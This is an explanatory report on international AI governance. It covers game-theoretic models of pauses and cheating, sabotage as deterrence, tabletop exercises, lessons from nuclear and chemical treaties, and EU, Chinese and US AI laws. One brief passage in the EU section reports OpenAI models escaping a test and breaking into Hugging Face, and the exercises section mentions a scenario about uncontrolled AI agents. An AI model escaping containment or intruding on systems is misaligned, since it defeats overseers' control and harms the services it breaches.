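The thresholds probably make a moratorium look easier than it is. In the model, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable state that races, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. A state that had stopped entirely would have no chance of winning, so it would need a stronger reason not to resume while its rival continued. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

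### When cheating pays

A state that has signed an agreement must still decide whether to keep it. Count the value of complying as zero. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, L the loss from getting caught, and p the probability of detection. A cheat expects to gain (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating fails to pay if this is negative:

pL > (1 − p)G

pL + pG > G

p > G / (G + L)

If L = 1, the probability of detection, p, must be above 0.5 when G = 1 and above 0.9 when G = 9.

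A belief that AI confers a decisive advantage raises G, because a state that cheated successfully would gain lasting power over its rival rather than a temporary commercial advantage. It also makes early detection essential, because a state that learns of a secret project after it has succeeded may be unable to punish the cheat. This is one reason the same inspections could be adequate for a rule on chatbots but wholly inadequate for a ban on superintelligence.

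States can also raise L. With G = 9 and L = 81, a 10% chance of detection is enough. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh stakes as high as a state's survival. The most obvious punishment is for the other side to resume racing, which is more credible than most because the other side would want to do it anyway. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that responding this way immediately also reduces what the first state to cheat can gain.

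Inspectors have incentives too. In the standard game described in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), inspections cost money and catch an offender only some of the time. If everyone complied, the inspector would stop inspecting to save money, and cheating would become worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, so some cheating continues. An agreement can avoid part of this problem by fixing the number of inspections in advance, but the chance of detection, p, still depends on that number. If inspectors examine half of all sites and catch 80% of the violations there, p is only 0.4.

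*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the condition to a pause between two AI powers. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the race resumes. So G is 0.7 and L is 1.5, and a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. That threshold is low, but a state that cheats anyway will then succeed 68% of the time. This level of detection deters only governments whose estimates of the payoffs match those in the model.

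An agreement to pause becomes harder to sustain over time. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. At the start, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch the paused leader. Two years later it needs only 5.7 months, because it has far more chips, so inspectors must work about twice as fast to have the same chance of catching it in time. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, which happens after 19 months in the example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement.

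Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The mechanism depends less on those numbers, since a country can use the chips it accumulates during a pause to break that pause later. A pause would last longer if the agreement limited chips as well as training, and would break down sooner between closely matched rivals. If both countries are equally capable and a six-month lead would be decisive, no monitoring that they would pay for is fast enough.

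Monitoring can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can reveal too much. This makes AI in general hard to control, because civilian and military systems look alike and armies use both. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect, since it would stand out from ordinary AI and states could keep its computers apart from those serving the military. That advantage would shrink if developers learned to spread such a project over many smaller sites.

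### Caring about the gap

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. But a state may refuse a deal that would make it richer if its rival would gain more, because the rival could turn the difference into military power. Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative gains.

Concern about a rival's gains can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state subtracts k times its rival's payoff from its own. In the stag hunt above, mutual restraint is then worth 6 − 6k to each state, and racing alone is worth 5 − k. Once k is above 0.2, a state would give up one point to take five from its rival, so racing alone becomes the better choice and cooperation fails. At k = 1, one state's gain is exactly the other's loss, and no agreement can benefit both.

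Enmity has a similar effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects, shared technology and common aims, but a state worried about relative gains will not want to share its technology.

Unequal power makes the terms harder to settle. In Gan's main example, each country expects half the control over the future if the race resumes. If the follower expects only 45%, it has more to gain from cheating and less to lose, and the pause lasts 11 months instead of 19. At 40%, it lasts about three months. A pause that freezes the leader's advantage may therefore be unstable unless the follower gets something in return, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits.

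### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain an AI race without relying on trust. Under what they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centres. They argue that such projects are fairly easy to sabotage and that the great powers are already in this position. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be ruined.

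In the compliance condition, the threat lowers G, because a state wins nothing from a wrecked project, and raises L. If G = 9 and a feared attack raises L from 1 to 27, the required probability of detection drops from 90% to 25%. But a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, so the threat complements monitoring and can't replace it.

The threat must also be believable. Katzke and Futerman, writing shortly before the proposal appeared, treated attacks of this kind as one of the main dangers of a race. A government might believe it could destroy enough of a rival's data centres and chip factories in a limited war, only for the war to escalate. The attack would have to come before the superintelligence was finished, when evidence about the project was still incomplete. A state could therefore start a war over a project that would have failed, or over an ordinary data centre.

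New technology can also make deterrence temporary, a problem that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise and Gan cites. A state might learn to protect its data centres or train models in places its rival can't find. The proposal is most useful for explaining why a government should hesitate before announcing a dash for superintelligence. It is a weaker basis for long-term stability because it gives both sides a reason to hide their most important work, which is what they would most need to disclose under an agreement.

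### Exercises with human players

Ministers get incomplete briefings, argue with colleagues and run out of time, rather than choosing from a payoff table. Simulation exercises try to capture some of these pressures by giving people roles in an invented crisis.

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about a race to advanced AI. Players represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In 2024, its facilitators drew lessons from 43 games played over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Races tended to destabilise the game, and cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. These lessons come from the facilitators' experience of the games, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would.

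RAND's later exercises are shorter and put all the players on one side. In a typical two-hour session, the players act as senior American officials advising the president. RAND's Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to roughly 13 players a run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the payoff tables. Players first learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI, and asks the government for help. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's, while those who stressed safety were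 willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who expected a large first-mover advantage also favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

The players, working from a briefing and to a deadline, reasoned roughly as the models predict. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage, which in the compliance condition means having a better estimate of G. But China's moves came from the script, so the exercise couldn't test whether the two sides would have reached an understanding or kept it.

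Other RAND scenarios leave even less room for a rival's choices:

- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran Robot Insurgency four times. American officials respond to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran Viral Uplift ten times with 119 participants. The crisis begins when someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic.
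- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

Role-play can reveal which arguments persuade people, what information they ask for and where a government's procedures would be too slow. It can't measure the chance of a treaty, because the organisers choose the crisis, the players face no voters or generals afterwards, and a person assigned to play China can only guess what Beijing would do. A more informative test would have former American and Chinese officials play their own countries, with briefings assigned at random. If half the groups were told that AGI would bring a decisive advantage and the other half that rivals would soon catch up, the difference in their choices would show how much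 that belief matters.

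## What earlier treaties on dangerous technology show

Since 1945 governments have tried several times to jointly control dangerous technologies, and their record covers much of what models and exercises leave out. For each attempt, it helps to ask what the parties controlled, who could inspect, who cheated, how others found out, and what work national authorities still did.

### The Baruch Plan

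In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not stop other countries from building them. It proposed a UN agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could supply a bomb. This would make inspection easier, because any such plant outside the agency would itself be a violation. National authorities could still conduct research and run power stations under licence from the agency.

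Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN that June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded that no great power be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed destroying all bombs first, within three months, while keeping the veto and letting each state punish violators under its own law. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland blocked it by abstaining. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

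Baruch and the Soviet delegates argued mostly about the veto, but the veto probably mattered little. If a great power had broken the agreement, the others would have had to decide whether to fight, whatever the UN's voting rules. The order of the steps was a harder problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, so the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn. They doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. The Soviet government would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal threat, and many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years.

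The plan also rested on two technical mistakes. Its designers believed they could treat reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which is impossible. They also thought uranium was rare. By the 1950s it had proved more abundant, so controlling the mines was no longer workable, as Summerscales explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026). An AI treaty that relied on the present bottleneck in chip production would run a similar risk.

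### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Scientists from both sides had just agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted on-site inspections.

The Americans at first asked for 20 visits a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace that figure to the idea of sampling 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. Suppose that inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test site. The Soviet Union's risk of getting caught would then have been:

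| Inspections a year | One secret test | Ten secret tests among the 100 tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious tremors, but seven visits still would not have reliably caught one isolated test. Three visits would have had some chance of exposing a programme that needed many tests. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers came from political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not from science.

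The United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing on the number of inspections under a nuclear test ban. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had offered eight to ten. Dean had made the offer in informal conversations without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The United States lowered its demand to seven in February 1963, as TIME recorded, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer to accept inspections.

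The number of inspections was therefore probably not the main obstacle. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy needed votes from senators, some of whom wanted a system that nobody could cheat.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. States could watch for violations with their own instruments, so the treaty didn't need on-site inspections. It greatly reduced fallout, but underground testing became routine and the arms race went on. States that can't agree on inspections may ban only what they can detect from outside, even if the activity they leave out matters more.

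With no political deal in place, an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley cites this as evidence that rivals can build a shared technical basis before they reach a political deal, but warns that they won't have 20 years to do this for AI.

### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the body Acheson and Lilienthal wanted. It owns no mines or bomb plants. Under its safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors use visits, cameras and seals to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. In June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. It carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by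 Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. National authorities license the plants, guard them and keep account of the nuclear material.

Safeguards work best at declared facilities. Iran began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s, and an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. The IAEA then inspected and found violations, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies. The agency could not itself punish Iran, so it reported to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions that each member state had to apply through its own law. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and Iran later began to break the limits.

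Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors back into them (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats. It may have other reasons to refuse, but the episode adds weight to the worry that threats of sabotage would drive AI projects into hiding.

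### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Members pass their own laws against such weapons and send in annual reports about their laboratories. A support office with three full-time staff handles the paperwork.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest known biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned its scale only when two of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, defected in 1989 and 1992.

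Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification for this failure. That is plausible, but inspectors might not have found the programme either. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, so an inspector may see nothing unusual. When the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, its ambassador objected that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried about companies' trade secrets.

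The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). About 100 inspectors check declared sites and watch members destroy their stockpiles. Each member must set up a national authority to enforce the ban at home and deal with the OPCW. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can request a challenge inspection, which may begin 12 hours after notice. The accused state has no right to refuse it.

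This power is of limited use because a government must first be willing to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states have not used challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators established this, and members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its ally. The investigators did their job, but the governments that received their findings couldn't agree to act on them.

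Rivals can also inspect each other without an international body. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other 95% of the time, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. Mutual inspection is simpler to set up, but it depends on the two governments' relations. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

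### Aviation: shared standards, national regulators

Between the world wars, some people wanted an international body to control aviation as well. Governments chose a lighter arrangement in the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under it, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards, and national regulators license pilots and certify aircraft. Other countries must recognise those licences and certificates if they were issued under rules that meet the minimum standards. A country whose rules differ from ICAO's standards must report the differences.

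ICAO does not approve aircraft designs itself, so much depends on the regulator in the manufacturer's country. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves before letting it fly again.

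This division of labour did not prevent the deception, but it let other countries protect themselves without waiting for the FAA or ICAO. It works partly because an aircraft has to land somewhere, and a regulator can keep it on the ground. The country that certifies an aircraft also usually has its own citizens on board, which gives it a reason to be careful. Medical AI software meets both conditions, while an open-weight model that helps with cyberattacks on foreigners meets neither.

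### How AI compares

| | Visibility of facilities | Ease of copying | Civilian value | Private ownership | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Large plants, though states have hidden some | Low: every bomb needs scarce material | Power and medicine | Very little at first, more later | Slow |
| Nuclear tests | High, except for some underground tests | Low | Very little | Almost none | Slow |
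| Biological weapons | Low: the work resembles ordinary biology | High: organisms multiply | Very high | High | Fast |
| Chemical weapons | Medium: many factories could make them | Medium: recipes spread, but someone must make each batch | High for ingredients and equipment | High | Slow |
| Aircraft | High | Low | Very high | High | Moderate |
| Frontier AI | High for large training runs, low for finished models | Very high once the weights are out | Very high | High | Very fast |

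A frontier model in training is somewhat like nuclear material, but once someone releases or steals its weights, it is more like a pathogen, which anyone with a sample can grow. The nuclear and chemical regimes are therefore better guides to controlling training than use.

Private ownership is probably less of an obstacle than early nuclear history suggests. Companies own most of the chemical and aircraft industries, and governments still apply shared rules to them. AI's pace of change is a bigger problem. The OPCW's 1997 procedures still largely work, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. The same researchers put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate paying normal UN salaries would struggle to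 hire people who could recognise a violation.

### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including several calls for an "IAEA for AI". Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology and that software is hard to detect. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more bombs bring little extra security to a country that can already strike back after any nuclear attack, but AI has no obvious point at which having more stops helping, so a government may never feel that it has enough. This objection is serious because, on one account in the review, the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each had become vulnerable to the other.

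According to the review, a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. The Baruch Plan, for instance, shows the danger of terms that lock in one country's lead. Some authors go further and treat the nuclear and chemical regimes as models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with inspections.

Earlier treaties are a better guide to how negotiations over AI fail than to what inspectors should measure. Governments fear spies, protect allies from punishment and dislike giving up an advantage first, and nothing about AI makes them less likely to do so. But methods that count a scarce physical material carry over only to chips, and only while dangerous models still need large numbers of them.

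AI may worsen the old conflict between inspection and secrecy. Daley argues that better analysis helps a monitor detect a banned training run, but the monitor can also use the same records to infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's computing reserves. The inspected state then offers less data, and the other side becomes more suspicious and asks for more, so better technology can make a deal harder to reach.

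### What a handful of cases can support

Exiles exposed Iran's secret programme and defectors exposed the Soviet one, but these two cases don't show that whistleblowers matter more than inspectors. Even if whistleblowers exposed only 22% of all secret programmes, there would be a 5% chance that they had exposed both of two programmes picked at random. These two were also not a random sample. In 1992 the IAEA's own samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced, so a different choice of cases would have made inspectors look more effective.

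The record also leaves out violations that were never detected. Counting known violations therefore makes weak inspections look better than they are, and a strict regime may look worse than a lax one only because it catches more violations.

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole struggle over the Baruch Plan as little more than one observation, since a single large shock might have changed the result. They recommend studying the decisions along the way more than the outcome. A few cases can refute sweeping claims, but they can't show how likely an AI treaty is to hold. Votkinsk disproves the claim that rival powers never accept each other's inspectors, and Biopreparat disproves the claim that signing a treaty is enough to ensure compliance.

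## How national AI laws have worked across borders

Some national laws already bind AI developers in other countries. The European Union's AI Act has the widest scope. China regulates AI services offered to its public, and three American states regulate frontier model developers.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's rules depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, will be legal if the companies involved manage the risks, keep records and let people oversee the system.

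Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Canadian developer of Heron would have to follow all these rules if it sold the model in Europe, and would need a representative there. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Act also covers foreign providers of AI systems if organisations in the EU use the output.

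The duties start at different times:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, without penalties |
| August 2026 | Power to enforce those duties, and a duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned |
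| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products, a year later than planned |

Since August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from model providers, test their models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

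The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the Office has moved from a cooperative approach to expecting providers to have their documents ready. Mätzler's firm represents foreign providers in the EU, so it sees the letters first-hand but also has a financial interest in companies worrying about them. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

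One of those powers might have helped a few weeks earlier, in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post.

Enforcement also depends on staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the size of the unit that evaluates models when the powers took effect. By October, critics in Europe were attacking the pace and funding of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A small team can monitor a handful of frontier developers, but CERRE points out that when power is concentrated in a few companies, they can also bargain with the state on more equal terms. The national authorities that will enforce most of the high-risk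 rules are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

### China's rules

China regulates AI one kind of service at a time rather than through a single law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep illegal content out of the results. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the government. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has needed a visible label and another hidden in the file's metadata.

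The newest rules cover AI that imitates a human personality. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

Officials have a lot of discretion in applying these rules. Völkerrechtsblog suggests that this may reduce lawsuits but also make selective enforcement more likely.

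The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including foreign services, which the authorities can block. They exempt developers that don't offer services to that public. A Chinese company could therefore sell a model only to foreigners without filing anything, even if the model was dangerous. CERRE describes Chinese AI companies as effectively subordinate to the state's aims, so Beijing could probably still stop the sales. But this would be at its discretion, so foreigners at risk could not rely on Beijing to act.

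### American states and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies with that much revenue.

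New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will also require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first state requirement of its kind, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

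These laws could protect people abroad more than one might expect of local laws. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and the victims need not be American. Several leading developers have their headquarters in the state, so it can enforce its rules against them directly. Large developers must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The EU has less power over such models because its rules for general-purpose models apply to those a provider puts on the European market.

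The Trump administration wants federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A White House framework of March 2026 again called for pre-emption and opposed creating a federal AI regulator. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* says it is uncertain whether the order would survive a constitutional challenge. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and New York was still registering developers under its own law in November 2026.

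Federal officials do intervene in other ways. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several. Together with the June order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide, this suggests that a government can publicly oppose AI regulation and still exercise a lot of control. Unlike California's law, the standards behind a secret decision are not available for foreign governments and users to read.

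### Do strict rules spread?

A "Brussels effect" was one of the four outcomes in Lancieri and colleagues' regulatory game. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted two forms of it for parts of the AI Act, then still a draft. In a de facto effect, companies follow EU rules elsewhere because a single version of a product is cheaper. In a de jure effect, other governments copy the rules into their own laws. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the de facto effect was especially likely for the high-risk systems of large American technology companies.

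The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, so nobody can test that part of the prediction yet. For now the best evidence comes from the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show compliance in another way.

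Most leading American developers accepted European rules for their models, but this is weak evidence that the EU changed their behaviour, because lawmakers were partly copying what companies already did. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a framework for managing severe risks in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must now have a similar framework, as must large developers under California's SB 53.

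According to a University of Turku article, the Brussels effect is prompting multinationals to adopt EU baseline rules, but the article gives no example of a company that has changed a product outside Europe. It would also be easy to give the EU too much credit for the spread of labels on AI-generated content. Europe, China and several American states have all turned to them, but China has required them for some deepfakes since January 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act.

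Some companies have done the opposite of selling one version everywhere:

- Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator.
- Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after the same regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts. It launched a more limited version in March 2025.
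- Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing EU competition rules.
- Meta's licences for its Llama 4 models and the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 grant no rights to people or companies based in the EU.

These cases are poor evidence about the AI Act, because the first three concerned data protection or competition law and Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation in general. But they show that separate versions of software can be cheap to make, which weakens the main reason to expect a de facto effect. A company can change a licence or switch off a feature by country much more easily than it can build a second factory.

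The de jure effect, in which other countries adopt laws like the EU's, has more support. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law in requiring risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" systems. It also requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and Völkerrechtsblog notes that many duties remain vague until officials write further rules. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

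Other governments took different approaches. Canada's proposed law on "high-impact" AI lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Japan passed a law that year to promote AI, with no penalties for developers. Countries have clearly copied the EU's categories more widely than its penalties. If the fine for breaking a copied rule is $20,000, the rule will do little to make a foreign company more careful.

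### Do companies leave?

There is little quantitative evidence that companies relocate to avoid AI rules. Völkerrechtsblog says that differing rules let companies operate from a permissive country and reach stricter markets through intermediaries, but it gives no figures. Much of the other evidence consists of threats to relocate and individual cases.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened offices in several EU cities. European rules may still affect where companies develop models, since a company can have a sales office in Munich and do all its training in Texas.

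AI companies do sometimes move to another country. Manus, which develops AI agents and has Chinese founders, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. But press reports linked the move to American limits on investment and chips, and to the company's hopes of winning Western customers.

The closest good measurements concern the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store and that the number of new apps fell by half. However, an app that disappears is different from a company that moves abroad and continues to operate. Small app makers may also respond differently from a frontier developer that spends billions of dollars on each generation of models.

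Fear of losing companies can weaken a law even if none leave. The University of Turku's article links the EU's delays to its reliance on small companies and startups, which heavy compliance costs could make less competitive. The EU also delayed because the technical standards were late. A study of relocation would miss this effect because the law is weakened before companies have to decide whether to leave.

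### What a few months can establish

In the EU's first four months of enforcement against model providers, its regulators have been questioning foreign developers, and providers have been preparing for those questions. That matters because many extraterritorial laws fail at this stage. It is too soon to judge the penalties. Under the GDPR, the first large fine (€50 million, against Google) came after eight months, and the record fine (€1.2 billion, against Meta) came after five years.

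Effects on safety will take longer to detect. Suppose that serious AI incidents happen at random, twice a year on average, and that a new law halves the rate. The chance of at most one incident in the first year would then be 74%, but it would be 41% even if the law did nothing, so a quiet year would be weak evidence of success. Five years would be more informative, because the chance of five incidents or fewer would be 62% if the law worked and only 7% if it didn't. New reporting duties complicate the comparison, since they can make recorded incidents rise while actual incidents fall.

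### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

AI laws played little visible part in one of the most serious cross-border AI risks of 2026. Researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. People everywhere rely on the same methods, but the companies took the problem to one government, the United States. They wrote in a joint statement that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

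Three news reports help to reconstruct who learned what. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) covers the American warning, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) covers Britain, and VandeHei's report, based on unnamed sources, covers the earlier private talks.

| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026 | The NSA and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI companies were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
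| Soon after the discoveries, on dates the companies withhold | The US government | The weaknesses themselves |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery, from its American partner through classified channels |
| 2 December | The public | AI companies had found something that affected some cryptography in current use |
| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses, which did not affect the newer American standards |

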